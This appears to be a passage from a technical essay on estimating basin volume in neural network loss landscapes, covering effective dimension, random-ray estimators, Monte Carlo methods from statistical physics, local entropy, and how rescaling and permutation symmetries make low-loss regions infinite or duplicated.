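which is half of N_eff with z = T/σ². So N_eff/2 plays the role of k/2, and it depends on the threshold, since a direction that counts as steep at a small T can count as flat at a larger one. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) likewise makes the count depend on a resolution, which it takes from the number of observations.

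### Fewer non-flat directions at a finite threshold

A count of directions determines how fast the volume shrinks, which is not enough to say how large it is. Compare basin A, with 10 non-flat directions of curvature 10⁴, and basin B, with 12 of curvature 1. Let every flat direction have length 1 in both, so that F = 1. Then

$$\frac{V_A}{V_B} = \frac{\omega_{10}}{\omega_{12}}\cdot\frac{10^{-20}}{2T} \approx \frac{0.95\times10^{-20}}{T}$$

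Counting flat directions predicts a larger volume for A, but A's volume is larger only when the threshold T is below about 10⁻²⁰. At T = 0.01, B's volume is larger by 18 orders of magnitude. Effective dimensionality is also misleading here. With σ = 1 and T = 0.01, it is 10.0 for A and 11.9 for B, which ranks A as the simpler solution.

With more directions, a much smaller difference in curvature is enough. If A has 10,000 non-flat directions of curvature 2 and B has 10,100 of curvature 1, A has the larger volume only below a threshold of about 10⁻²⁷. Measurements cannot get close to that threshold. Scherlis and Belrose's search for radii already failed at 10⁻⁶ nats.

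Lucius Bushnaq raised essentially this objection in a comment on Hebbar's post. He argued that once a prior limits the flat directions, it matters a great deal whether a non-flat direction is extremely steep or half as wide as the prior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call curvature less significant than the exponent of T. That is right in the limit they study, but the examples show that the limit can be far away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, limits the same claim to points just around the minimum.

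The amount of training data roughly indicates which loss thresholds matter. In Bayesian inference with N examples, a parameter setting's weight is proportional to exp(−NL), where L is its average loss, so differences in L matter once they exceed about 1/N. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that the theorem that Bayesian inference favours regions with fewer effective parameters holds in the limit of infinite data. For the basins with 10 and 12 non-flat directions, a Bayesian sampler would become more likely to land in A than in the other basin at about 6 × 10²⁰ examples.

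### Where the Hessian miscounts

Counting zero eigenvalues can also get the exponent wrong. The loss x⁴ is below T on an interval of length 2T^(1/4), so the exponent is 1/4, half that of a quadratic direction. But the second derivative of x⁴ is zero at the minimum, and counting the direction as flat gives a volume that doesn't shrink with T.

The loss x²y² is zero on both axes, and its Hessian vanishes where they cross. Within the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the region below the threshold has an area of

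$$4\sqrt{T}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1T\Big)$$

This is 1.32 at T = 0.01 and 0.032 at T = 10⁻⁶, so it shrinks roughly like √T, as if there were one non-flat direction. The Hessian has one non-flat direction everywhere on the axes except at the crossing, where it has none. A count of zero would absurdly imply that the loss was zero everywhere, as *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* says of a similar case. Lau and colleagues' local learning coefficient generalizes k/2 to such points. It is the exponent of T in the limit of small thresholds, and equals ¼ for x⁴ and ½ for x²y².

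### The slope that random rays measure

Scherlis and Belrose measured how their volume estimates depend on the threshold. On a log-log plot, the estimates for Pythia 31M fell roughly on a line with slope n/2, as if all n directions were non-flat. Each tenfold increase in the threshold therefore multiplied the estimate by a number with about 15 million digits. The 3.4-million-parameter image classifier had a similar slope for thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. Scherlis and Belrose contrast this with research on the learning coefficient, where n/2 is an upper bound that measured values don't reach.

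The slope is what random rays produce for any number of non-flat directions. Along a ray in direction u, a quadratic loss rises as ½t²uᵀHu. The factor uᵀHu = Σλ_i u_i² is positive for almost every u as long as a single curvature is positive, because a random direction always has some component along the steep one. The ray's radius is then √(2T/uᵀHu), and the estimate from K rays is

$$\hat V = \omega_n\,(2T)^{n/2}\,\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(u_j^{T}Hu_j\big)^{-n/2}$$

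Doubling T multiplies every term by 2^(n/2), whether k is 1 or n. A preconditioner changes the rays' directions but not this scaling. With a Gaussian measure, the slope stays close to n/2 as long as the rays end well before the distance where most of the Gaussian's weight lies. The measurements show that the divergence rises quadratically along the sampled rays, since a fourth-power rise would have given a slope of n/4, but they don't show how many directions are flat.

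Scherlis and Belrose offer two other explanations. They suspect either the KL divergence, which they consider less degenerate than the training loss, or the Gaussian measure, which smoothly cuts off the flat directions. But the Gaussian would lower the true slope, because a flat direction contributes a factor of 1 at every threshold and so adds nothing to the slope.

The KL divergence can't account for the image classifier's slope either. It was averaged over 1,024 images with ten classes, so it depends on only 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 independent quantities. As the threshold approaches zero, the slope for the full sublevel set is at most half that, or 4,608. The upper bound is higher for a star domain, because straight lines leave a curved valley. In the two-parameter network, the star domain around (1,1) shrinks like T^(3/4), while the part of the valley inside a fixed box shrinks like T^(1/2).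 If every flat direction of the classifier curved away like this, the slope could reach about 850,000, but the measured slope was about 1.7 million.

Estimates from random rays all scale in the same way with the threshold T, so they miss the advantage in volume that fewer non-flat directions bring at low thresholds. Suppose a network of 1,000 parameters has a basin A with 10 non-flat directions and a basin B with 12. The curvatures add up to 100,000 for A and 12 for B, so estimates from typical rays make B larger by roughly 2,000 orders of magnitude at every threshold. In fact, B is larger by 18 orders of magnitude at T = 0.01, and A is larger when T is below 10⁻²⁰.

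Methods that move through the low-loss region, instead of measuring along rays from a single point, can find the smaller exponents. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used noisy gradient steps to estimate the exponent in networks without nonlinear activations, where the true learning coefficient is known from theory. Their estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

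## Monte Carlo methods from statistical physics

Physicists measure the volume of basins using random walks inside them. Each step starts from a point already in the basin, so the walk can follow long, thin or bent parts that rays from the minimum almost never enter. This method has been used to measure basins of attraction in up to 254 dimensions.

### Counting the ways that grains can jam

The method came from research on sand. Heat doesn't noticeably move grains of sand, so the standard formula for the probability of each arrangement at a given temperature doesn't apply to them. In the late 1980s, Edwards and Oakeshott proposed treating all stable packings of the grains as equally likely. Testing this proposal seemed to require listing every possible packing.

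In simulations, soft particles sit in a box and repel each other when they overlap. The positions of all the particles form one point in a high-dimensional space, and steepest descent on the energy takes almost every point to a minimum. At high density, the minima are jammed packings, and their basins of attraction fill the whole space. Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, explain that the number of packings is then

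$$\Omega = \frac{\mathcal V}{\langle v\rangle}$$

where 𝒱 is the volume of the whole space, which follows from the size of the box, and ⟨v⟩ is the mean volume of a basin. A sample of basins is enough to estimate the mean, so nobody has to list them all.

Starting descents from random points samples each basin with a probability proportional to its volume, which biases the average volume upward. Suppose one basin has a volume of 900 and 100 others have a volume of 1 each. Random starts land in the large basin 90% of the time, so the sampled volumes average about 810. Dividing the total volume of 1,000 by this average gives about one basin instead of 101. Averaging 1/v corrects the bias, because that average is 0.101 and its inverse is the true mean volume of 9.9. In practice, small basins can dominate the average of 1/v even though random starts rarely find them. Researchers therefore fit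 a smooth curve to the sampled volumes and compute the correction from the curve, so the estimated number of packings depends partly on the fit.

Physicists used this method to test the proposal on 64 disks. They compared log Ω with the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of the space that basin i occupies. These quantities are equal only if all basins have the same volume. When Casiulis and Martiniani reanalysed the data, the quantities agreed only at the density where the disks are about to come loose. At higher densities, packings with lower energy had larger basins and were therefore more likely.

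### Measuring one basin with springs

To measure a single basin, researchers tie a random walker to the minimum x₀ with an imaginary spring of stiffness k and forbid it to leave the basin. The spring gives nearby points more weight than distant ones, and the total weight is

$$v_k = \int_{\text{basin}} e^{-\frac12 k|x-x_0|^2}\,dx$$

Without a spring, k is 0 and v₀ is the volume of the basin. With a very stiff spring, almost all the weight lies well inside the basin, so v_k is close to the Gaussian integral (2π/k)^(n/2), which is known exactly. A series of springs connects the known value to the unknown one:

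1. Choose a series of stiffnesses that runs from very stiff down to zero, and start one walk for each.
2. Propose a small random step. Run a full descent from the new point, and reject the step if the descent ends at a different minimum. Otherwise, accept the step with a probability that depends on how much it stretches the spring.
3. From time to time, let walks with neighbouring stiffnesses swap positions, under a rule that preserves the distribution of points that each walk should visit.
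4. Use the recorded distances from the minimum to estimate the ratio between the values of v_k for neighbouring stiffnesses.
5. Multiply the known value by all the ratios to get v₀.

Physicists call −ln v_k a free energy, so step 4 estimates free-energy differences. The older way to do this is thermodynamic integration. The derivative of ln v_k with respect to k is minus half the mean squared distance from the minimum, so

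$$\ln v_0 = \ln v_K + \frac12\int_0^K \big\langle|x-x_0|^2\big\rangle_k\,dk$$

where K is the largest stiffness. Each walk supplies the mean squared distance at one stiffness, and the n-dimensional integral becomes a one-dimensional one.

*Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) instead. MBAR combines the samples from all the walks and solves for the free energies that best fit them. It also estimates the statistical error. It can use springs of negative stiffness, which push the walker outward into thin regions it would otherwise rarely visit.

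Their region of known volume was a small ball around the minimum, with about 90% of its volume inside the basin. They corrected for the other 10% by sampling points in the ball directly. Halving or doubling the ball's radius made no difference beyond the statistical error, and the basin volumes agreed closely with those from thermodynamic integration.

### How the walks find the long directions

In the thousand-dimensional ellipsoid with half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 10, random rays underestimated the volume by 352 orders of magnitude. A spring of stiffness k alone would let the walker spread about 1/√k along each axis, but the ellipsoid limits the spread to about R/√n along an axis of radius R. As the spring weakens, the spread therefore stops growing at k ≈ 1,000 along the short axes and at k ≈ 10 along the long ones. Between those values, the spread along each of the 500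 long axes grows about tenfold, so v_k grows by a factor of roughly 10^500. The researchers don't need to know in advance which axes are long.

The intermediate springs make this factor measurable. With 100 of them between the two stiffnesses, v_k grows by a factor of about 10^5 from each spring to the next. The samples averaged to estimate each ratio vary by a factor of only about two, so a moderate number of them gives a good estimate. Estimating the whole factor in one step, from the stiffest spring to the loosest, would again depend on samples that practically never occur.

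Casiulis and Martiniani tested the method on cubes, whose volumes are known. In 1,000 dimensions, most of a cube's volume lies far toward the corners, and only about one in 10^76 lines drawn from the centre in random directions reaches that far before leaving the cube. A loosely tied walker also tends to get stuck in one of the 2^1000 corners. Swapping solves this because the walker can trade places with one near the centre and later move into a different corner.

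In 500 dimensions, they used 100 walks of 500,000 steps each, and the error stayed below 10%, or about 0.04 in the base-ten logarithm. For comparison, they scattered 10^8 random points in the smallest ball that contains the cube, and by 30 dimensions practically none landed in the cube.

The cube is an easy test because it is convex, so the polynomial-time guarantee for approximating volumes with random walks covers it. (Computing the volume exactly is much harder. As Martiniani and colleagues note, it is NP-hard even for convex bodies with flat faces, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.)

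This guarantee doesn't cover basins of arbitrary shape. If a narrow passage leads from the region around the minimum to a second chamber, every walk may miss the passage. In 1,000 dimensions, a chamber twice as wide as that region in every direction would have 10^301 times its volume. The statistical error wouldn't reflect the missing volume, because MBAR computes it only from points that the walks visited.

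### The shape of a packing's basin

The distances recorded during the walks also give a basin's radial profile, which is how much of its volume lies at each distance from the minimum. Wang–Landau sampling, a related method, can sort volume by energy instead. Martiniani and colleagues measured the 93-dimensional basins of packings of 32 spheres. Near the minimum, almost every direction stays inside the basin. Further out, the fraction of directions that stay inside falls exponentially, but the space available at each distance grows even faster for a while. In disordered packings, most of the volume lay at distances where only about one random point in 10^30 belonged to the basin.

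A minimum can also be far from the middle of its basin. In crystal-like packings the basin was nearly symmetric around the minimum. In disordered packings the minimum was well off centre, and the basin's radial profile resembled that of a 93-dimensional cube measured from one of its corners.

All these measurements depend on assigning each point to the right basin, and Martiniani and colleagues did this with a fast optimizer. The fast optimizers FIRE and L-BFGS already misassign many points with eight particles. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* showed that their accuracy falls exponentially with the number of disks, and that beyond about 64 disks they practically never find the right minimum. In a two-dimensional slice through the space for 128 disks, neither optimizer assigned any of 640,000 points correctly. The researchers checked the assignments against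 those from CVODE, a differential equation solver, after tightening its error tolerance until the destinations of their test points stopped changing.

These errors raise the estimated dimension of the basin boundaries. In the slice for 128 disks, the estimate was 1.34 with L-BFGS, 1.24 with FIRE, and 1.17 with CVODE, the closest to the value of 1 for a smooth curve. The boundary estimate alone does not settle whether the basins are fractal, but another measurement also suggests that they are not. Along random lines through the space, the lengths of the stretches inside a single basin clustered around a typical value, whereas a fractal pattern would have no typical length.

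The researchers also used the tethered walks to measure five basins at each of several system sizes, from 16 to 128 disks. With 128 disks, the procedure took weeks on a full node of a computing cluster. The fast optimizers overestimated the volumes, and the error grew with the number of disks. FIRE counted many points outside a basin as inside it, probably because its momentum carries it over ridges. All the basins together fill the space, so the fast optimizers must underestimate the volumes of other basins. Random starts mostly select large basins, so the researchers suspect that fast optimizers overestimate large basins and underestimate small ones. They therefore question the scope of earlier results that relied on fast optimizers, including the radial profiles of Martiniani and colleagues and the test with 64 disks.

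### From packings to neural networks

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, proposed measuring the basins of neural networks in the same way. They had found 142 minima for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and has about 8,000 parameters. The minima had similar error rates on test images, between 13.3% and 16.2%, but often misclassified different images. The volumes of their basins would show how likely training is to end at each one. Ballard and colleagues didn't measure these volumes, and in 2024 Casiulis and Martiniani still listed neural networks as a future application.

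The main obstacle is the computation needed to check whether a point belongs to the basin, because for a network every proposed step requires a complete training run. The measurements on disks used 64 walks of roughly a million steps each, or about 64 million descents per basin. Even if a network trained in one second, that many runs would take one processor two years. The number of springs is a smaller problem, because Casiulis and Martiniani estimate that it only has to grow like √n if the stiffnesses are well chosen.

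Researchers would also first have to group the solutions that lie in the same connected valley, although penalizing large weights, as Ballard and colleagues did, removes some of the exactly flat directions.

Ly and Gong argue that riddled basins exist in deep learning. Such basins would be less of a problem for walks than for rays, because a walk jumps from one point to the next and the points in between don't have to belong to the basin. The soft-sphere result doesn't settle whether riddled basins exist in networks, because it concerns exact steepest descent, while Ly and Gong studied training with finite steps.

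The method would need far less computation for a low-loss region, since checking whether a point belongs to it takes only one evaluation of the loss. The same 64 million steps would then take 64 million evaluations, still about 1,300 times as many as Fan and colleagues used for each volume. But the walks could follow the region around bends, such as those of the curved strip in the two-parameter network.

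Very unequal curvatures would still slow the walks down. A walk that takes equally long steps in every direction has to keep them short enough for the steepest direction. Crossing the basin in a direction where it is 1,000 times as wide then takes about a million times as many steps, because the distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps. These methods would therefore also need some form of preconditioning.

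### Local entropy

Researchers can measure how much low-loss volume lies at a given distance from a solution, rather than the volume of a whole basin. The logarithm of this volume, usually divided by the number of parameters, is the local entropy. It resembles the radial profile of a basin, but it includes every low-loss point at that distance, even points that a barrier separates from the solution.

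The idea comes from the binary perceptron, a single-layer network whose N weights are each +1 or −1. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews what physicists have learned about it. The number of possible solutions is finite, and the distance between two solutions is the fraction of weights that differ. When the labels are random, solutions typically exist if there are fewer than about 0.83 training examples per weight.

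Almost all of these solutions are isolated, and reaching another one means changing a number of weights proportional to N. Exponentially many local minima with nonzero error also trap standard Monte Carlo algorithms. Learning should therefore be very hard, yet some simple algorithms succeed by finding rare, dense clusters of solutions. These clusters contain a negligible share of all solutions, but they attract many learning algorithms, and the solutions in them generalize well.

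Because the clusters are so rare, an average over all solutions misses them. Physicists therefore give each solution W a weight of 𝒩(W,d)^y, where 𝒩(W,d) is the number of solutions at distance d from W and y sets how strongly to favour solutions with many neighbours. Suppose there are 10^20 isolated solutions, each with one other solution at distance d, and 10^10 clustered solutions, each with 10^8. At y = 1, the isolated solutions have a total weight of 10^20 and the clustered ones 10^18. At y = 2, the clustered solutions outweigh the isolated ones, 10^26 to 10^20.

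In the binary perceptron, successful learning algorithms end up in a tiny minority of the solutions. This is a counterexample to the idea that learning algorithms must find each kind of solution in proportion to its total number or volume. It fits better with the idea that they favour solutions with many others nearby. The perceptron has discrete weights and a single layer, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens in deep networks, but it shows that algorithms that prefer large local volume need not find the most common kind of solution.

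Bae and Jeong measured local entropy in networks with continuous weights, using the sampler that they had checked on a perceptron. In the strict definition, only networks that classify every training example correctly count. Their average of exp(−100L) gives a softer version:

$$\phi(r) = \frac1n\ln\big\langle e^{-100L}\big\rangle_r$$

where the average is over all directions at a distance of r√n from the solution. At r = 1, the root-mean-square change per weight is 1. The formula leaves out the growth of the space with distance, which is the same for all networks of the same size.

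They used this measure to find out how the arrangement of the training labels affects the loss landscape. In their main experiment, each dataset had 512 points in a square, half with one label and half with the other. They varied the arrangement from a fine mixture of labels to large patches with a single label. They trained ten networks on each of 60 datasets for each of 18 settings, then measured the surroundings of all 10,800 solutions, each with 2,545 parameters.

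The more finely the labels were mixed, the more steeply local entropy fell close to the solution. Further out, it fell slowly and at nearly the same rate for every setting. Bae and Jeong also found, in networks with 2,461 parameters that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, that local entropy fell more steeply near the solution when a larger share of the labels was flipped, up to 50%.

This suggests that solutions to harder labelling problems have less room around them. But changing the labels also changes the loss, so the experiment compares solutions to different problems. It doesn't show which of two solutions to the same problem has more room around it, or which one training would reach.

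Weighting by exp(−100L) makes the sampling easier, but it also counts networks that fit the training data poorly. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, a network that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so it is weighted by about 10^−30. If networks that fit well make up a smaller fraction than that at some distance, poor ones can dominate the average. For the most finely mixed labels, the weighted networks at r = 1 classified only 59.8% of the training examples correctly, compared with about 93% for the least mixed. So at that distance, local entropy for the hardest datasets mostly measures networks that don't fit the training data.

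## Infinite volume and duplicate solutions caused by symmetry

A random walk can follow a low-loss region around its bends, but in many networks the region extends infinitely far, mainly because of symmetry. A symmetry is a rule for changing the parameters that leaves the network's function the same. Continuous symmetries turn each solution into a curve or surface of equivalent solutions, often an infinitely large one, while discrete symmetries create separate copies of each solution.

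### Rescaling makes every minimum infinitely large

A ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. If we multiply all the weights going into a hidden neuron by α, its output becomes α times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change.

Dinh and colleagues apply the same α to a whole hidden layer. Take a network without biases, with one hidden layer. Let θ₁ be its n₁ incoming weights and θ₂ its n₂ outgoing weights. The rescaling is

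$$T_\alpha(\theta_1,\theta_2) = (\alpha\theta_1,\ \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$$

Their theorem says that at any minimum where neither θ₁ nor θ₂ is zero, the connected sublevel set has infinite volume at every threshold above the minimum's loss. The proof starts with a small box B around the minimum, with sides of length 2r and volume v = (2r)^(n₁+n₂). Because the loss is continuous, we can make the box small enough to lie entirely below the threshold and to avoid θ₁ = 0. T_α turns B into another box, whose networks compute the same functions and therefore also lie below the threshold. Increasing or decreasing α gradually from 1 connects the two boxes. T_α multiplies n₁ coordinates by α and divides n₂ by α, so

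$$\operatorname{vol}(T_\alpha B) = \alpha^{\,n_1-n_2}\,v$$

If the layers have different sizes, a single box is enough. Its volume grows without limit as α increases if n₁ is larger than n₂, and as α approaches zero if n₁ is smaller. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 78,400 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the box's volume by 2^77,400, or about 10^23,300.

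If the layers have the same size, every box has volume v, so the proof needs infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. Let m be the largest absolute value of any weight in θ₁. Inside B, that weight's absolute value is at most m + r and at least m − r. Now choose

$$\alpha = \frac{2(m+r)}{m-r}$$

In T_αB, the same weight has an absolute value of at least α(m − r) = 2(m + r), so the two boxes cannot overlap. Applying T_α again gives another box further out, and so on forever. The volume is therefore at least v + v + v + …, which is infinite.

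The two-parameter network with loss (ab−1)² has the same rescaling. With a threshold of 0.01, a box with r = 0.04 fits around (1,1), and α is about 2.17. The next boxes, centred at (2.17, 0.46) and (4.69, 0.21), get wider and flatter, but each has an area of 0.0064.

Dinh and colleagues note that the argument extends to deeper ReLU networks and to networks with biases. They conclude that all minima are equally flat when flatness is measured by this volume. A poisoned minimum and one that generalizes well both have infinite volume, so the ratio of their volumes is undefined. Cutting the regions off at a large distance would make the volumes finite. But if the layers differ in size, most of each rescaled family's volume would then lie near the cutoff, and the comparison would mainly concern networks with enormous weights in one layer.

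Volume estimates based on curvature have the same problem. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which rescaling visibly changed the small eigenvalues of the Hessian without changing the function. In the two-parameter network, if we add 0.01 to every eigenvalue to keep the volume finite, the curvature formula gives the solution (10, 0.1) about a seventh of the volume of (1, 1), although both compute the same function.

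### When the star domain survives rescaling

Unlike the connected sublevel set, the star domain around (1,1) has a finite area. Fan and colleagues calculated this area for any solution (b, 1/b). If the low-loss region consists of the points where ab lies between 1 − s and 1 + s, the area is

$$V = 2\sqrt{2s(1+s)} + 2s\ln\frac{1+\sqrt{\frac{s}{1+s}}}{1-\sqrt{\frac{s}{1+s}}} - (1-s)\ln\frac{1+\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1+s}}}{1-\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1+s}}}$$

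The area does not depend on the scale b. For s = 0.1, the area is 0.24 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the valley floor. Fan and colleagues suggest that basin volume may therefore be more robust than other measures of flatness, but are unsure whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

The rescaling T_α is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines. It therefore maps the star domain around θ exactly onto the star domain around T_α(θ) and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁−n₂), just as it does for a box. The volume stays the same only if the rescaling multiplies as many parameters as it divides, as in the two-parameter network, where it multiplies one and divides the other.

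Most layers are not balanced in this way. For handwritten digits, Fan and colleagues used hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. With 784 inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, a bias and 128 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights multiplies the volume of the star domain by 2^657. Doing this for all 256 neurons multiplies it by about 10^50,600, and the network still computes the same function.

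The attention heads of transformers are an exception. A head uses two weight matrices of the same size to compute query and key vectors, then multiplies queries with keys to compare positions in a text. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how any invertible matrix can transform the query weights if a matching matrix transforms the key weights to cancel the effect. The two changes in volume also cancel, so this symmetry preserves the star domain's volume.

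Rescaling can change the estimate from random rays even when the volume stays the same. Suppose the region around a solution were a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, half of them incoming weights and half outgoing. Rescaling with α = 10 turns it into an ellipsoid of the same volume, with 500 radii of 10 and 500 of 0.1. A typical ray now gives a volume estimate about 850 orders of magnitude lower.

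Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by applying filter scaling to their random directions, so that rescaling a whole layer also rescales the directions. Rescaling a single neuron can still change the result, because its outgoing weights belong to filters in the next layer whose size also depends on weights from other neurons. Their results for handwritten digits showed the same trends without filter scaling, but with more scatter, so differences in layer scale probably don't explain those trends.

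### Straight directions that never end

A star domain cuts off curved valleys, but it includes straight ones however long they are. Most classifiers have some.

One source of infinite volume is the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector, however large, to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, whatever the other weights are. If the last layer doesn't share its weights with another layer, the star domain therefore has infinite ordinary volume, whether we define it by loss or by behaviour. In a network with batch normalization, multiplying the weights into a normalized neuron by any positive number also has no effect, which gives another infinitely long straight path.

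The data can also leave weights unconstrained, as Scherlis and Belrose found with pixels that their validation images never used. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) describes the general case. Suppose a layer has n inputs plus a constant input for the bias, and the examples span only r of these n + 1 dimensions. Each neuron's weights can then change in n + 1 − r independent directions without changing its response to any example. With 500 training images of 784 pixels, r is at most 500, so each neuron in the first layer has at least 285 such directions.

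Inactive neurons also create infinite volume. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training example, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the training loss. Its incoming weights are fairly free too, since lowering the bias keeps the output at zero.

Random rays almost never point exactly along these directions, so the estimator still returns a finite number, but that number tends to grow as we sample more rays.

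Many flat directions in trained networks are long but finite. In the small handwritten-digit classifiers that Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied, many neurons were active for only some images. A parameter change that affected only how such a neuron responded to the other images did not alter the network's output until it was large enough to switch the neuron on. In networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer, 16% to 64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers were flat under Lanzillotta and Hofmann's approximation, which keeps the set of active neurons fixed. Only 0% to 7% came from unused input dimensions and were therefore exactly flat at any distance.

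In a network with 64 neurons per layer, the median radius along the flat directions was about 300 times that along ordinary ones. In three networks of this width, straight flat directions made up about 94% of the directions that left the outputs unchanged to first order, and most of the rest came from rescaling, which produces curved valleys. So at least in these small networks, most flat directions are straight, and a star domain can include them for some distance.

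### Scaling up a correct classifier

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, adds another endless direction. Take a ReLU network with K layers and no biases. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its scores by c^K, because each layer contributes one factor of c. If f_y is the score of the correct label, the loss on one example is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{-(f_y-f_j)}\Big)$$

If the network classifies every example correctly, all the margins f_y − f_j are positive. Multiplying the weights by c > 1 multiplies the margins by c^K, where K is the number of layers, so the loss falls towards zero as c grows. In a two-layer network with two classes, for example, doubling the weights raises a margin of 3 to 12 and lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.000006. The loss therefore never reaches the threshold along the ray from the anchor θ directly away from the origin.

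Nearby directions also have infinite radius if the loss at θ is strictly below the threshold. Let u be a unit vector close to θ/|θ|. The point θ + tu equals (|θ| + t) times a weighted average of θ/|θ| and u. This average is close to θ/|θ|, so the margins at the two points are almost the same. Scaling the average by |θ| + t multiplies its margins by (|θ| + t)^K, which makes them at least almost as large as the margins at θ. The loss therefore stays below the threshold throughout a narrow but solid cone of directions, and the star domain has infinite volume.

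Randomly sampled directions almost never fall in this cone. Far from the anchor, the network with weights θ + tu behaves like one with weights u, scaled up. If the network with weights u misclassifies any training example, scaling up its weights drives the loss to infinity. So, apart from ties, a random ray can stay in the basin forever only if the network with weights u classifies the whole training set correctly. If a random network's predictions were independent and uniform over ten classes, the chance of it classifying 1,000 examples correctly would be 10^−1,000.

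Biases break the exact scaling, but the volume remains infinite. Scaling up only the last layer's weights and biases by c multiplies every margin by c, and this still works after small changes to the other parameters. Where Huang and colleagues' networks classified every training example correctly, the finite volumes they reported were therefore lower bounds on infinite ones. These volumes can still indicate how far typical rays reach, but they don't estimate the volume of the star domain. A region defined by the KL divergence avoids this particular problem, because scaling up the scores makes the network more confident than the anchor and eventually moves it outside the region.

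### Copies from reordering neurons

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, so a solution can have up to h! copies. For h = 1,024, that is about 10^2,640. If the activation function is tanh, flipping the signs of all of a neuron's weights also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by 2^1,024, or about 10^308. In an experiment with two hidden neurons, *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) plotted the output weights of 10,000 trained networks. The main cluster appeared twice, as expected from the symmetry.

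The copies usually don't affect comparisons. Two solutions of the same architecture whose neurons are all active and different each have h! copies, so the factor cancels when we compare their total volumes. The factor also barely changes the exponent of a very small probability. Even a hundred layers of 1,024 neurons would add only about 264,000 to an exponent the size of Pythia 31M's, −360 million.

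The factor of 1,024! doesn't cancel if one solution has inactive neurons. Suppose 100 of the 1,024 neurons are inactive on all the training data. We can swap any two of them by gradually moving each one's weights to the other's values. The loss doesn't change because both neurons stay inactive along the way. Orderings that differ only in the inactive neurons belong to the same connected region, so there are at most 1,024!/100! separate regions, or about 10^2,482. Multiplying the region's volume by 1,024! would overcount the total by a factor of 10^158.

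If k neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, swapping them doesn't move the point, so only h!/k! copies are distinct. Duplicate neurons also create infinite straight lines of equivalent solutions. When two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can add any amount to one neuron's outgoing weights and subtract it from the other's without changing the network's output.

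Adding one spare neuron to each layer can connect all the copies of a solution that differ only in the order of their neurons. Zhao and colleagues describe a proof of this for tanh networks that otherwise have no more neurons than their function needs. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, we can change its incoming weights without affecting the function. We can match them to those of another neuron, A, and then shift A's outgoing weights across to it. A is now the spare neuron, and repeating these steps can produce any order. The function stays the same throughout, so all h! copies lie in one connected low-loss region, and multiplying that region's volume by the number of copies would count the same volume many times.

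### Removing the symmetries

One remedy is to choose a single representative from each set of equivalent networks. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) go through a trained ReLU network from the first layer upwards. They divide each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector by its length and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number, which leaves the network's function unchanged. They then fix the length of the last layer's weight vector. Each hidden neuron's incoming weights now lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the last layer's weights lie on a sphere of their own. The product of these spheres is a generalized torus, or doughnut shape, with finite total volume, so no region in it can have infinite volume.

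Fixing the last layer's length preserves the predicted label but not the loss, because it changes the network's confidence. Pittorino and colleagues therefore studied training error instead of loss. They compared ordinary solutions with solutions from a method that seeks flatness and from a method designed to find solutions that generalize badly. In two-dimensional slices, the basins had the expected relative sizes only after normalization. The geometry they used ignores biases, and they note that other normalizations would also be reasonable.

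That choice can determine which basin looks larger. Suppose the two-parameter network had one valley along ab = 1 and another along ab = 100, each containing the points where ab is within 0.1 of that value. Both valleys have a length of 0.2 if we pick the representatives with a = 1, but their lengths are about 0.14 and 0.014 if we pick those with a = b. In a network with thousands of neurons, such factors could multiply into many orders of magnitude.

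We can remove the reordering symmetry by requiring the neurons' biases to be in increasing order, which keeps only 1/h! of the space. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports the objection that if the biases are all close to zero, tiny changes reorder them, so the constraint leaves most of the duplication in place.

A more abstract approach treats each set of equivalent networks as a single point in a quotient space. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness in this space as the trace of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change. If SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at a solution, meaning that a step doesn't enlarge small deviations on average, this trace is at most 2B/η. The bound applies to solutions that fit the training data exactly under a squared loss. It doesn't directly give a volume,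 which depends on the Hessian's determinant.

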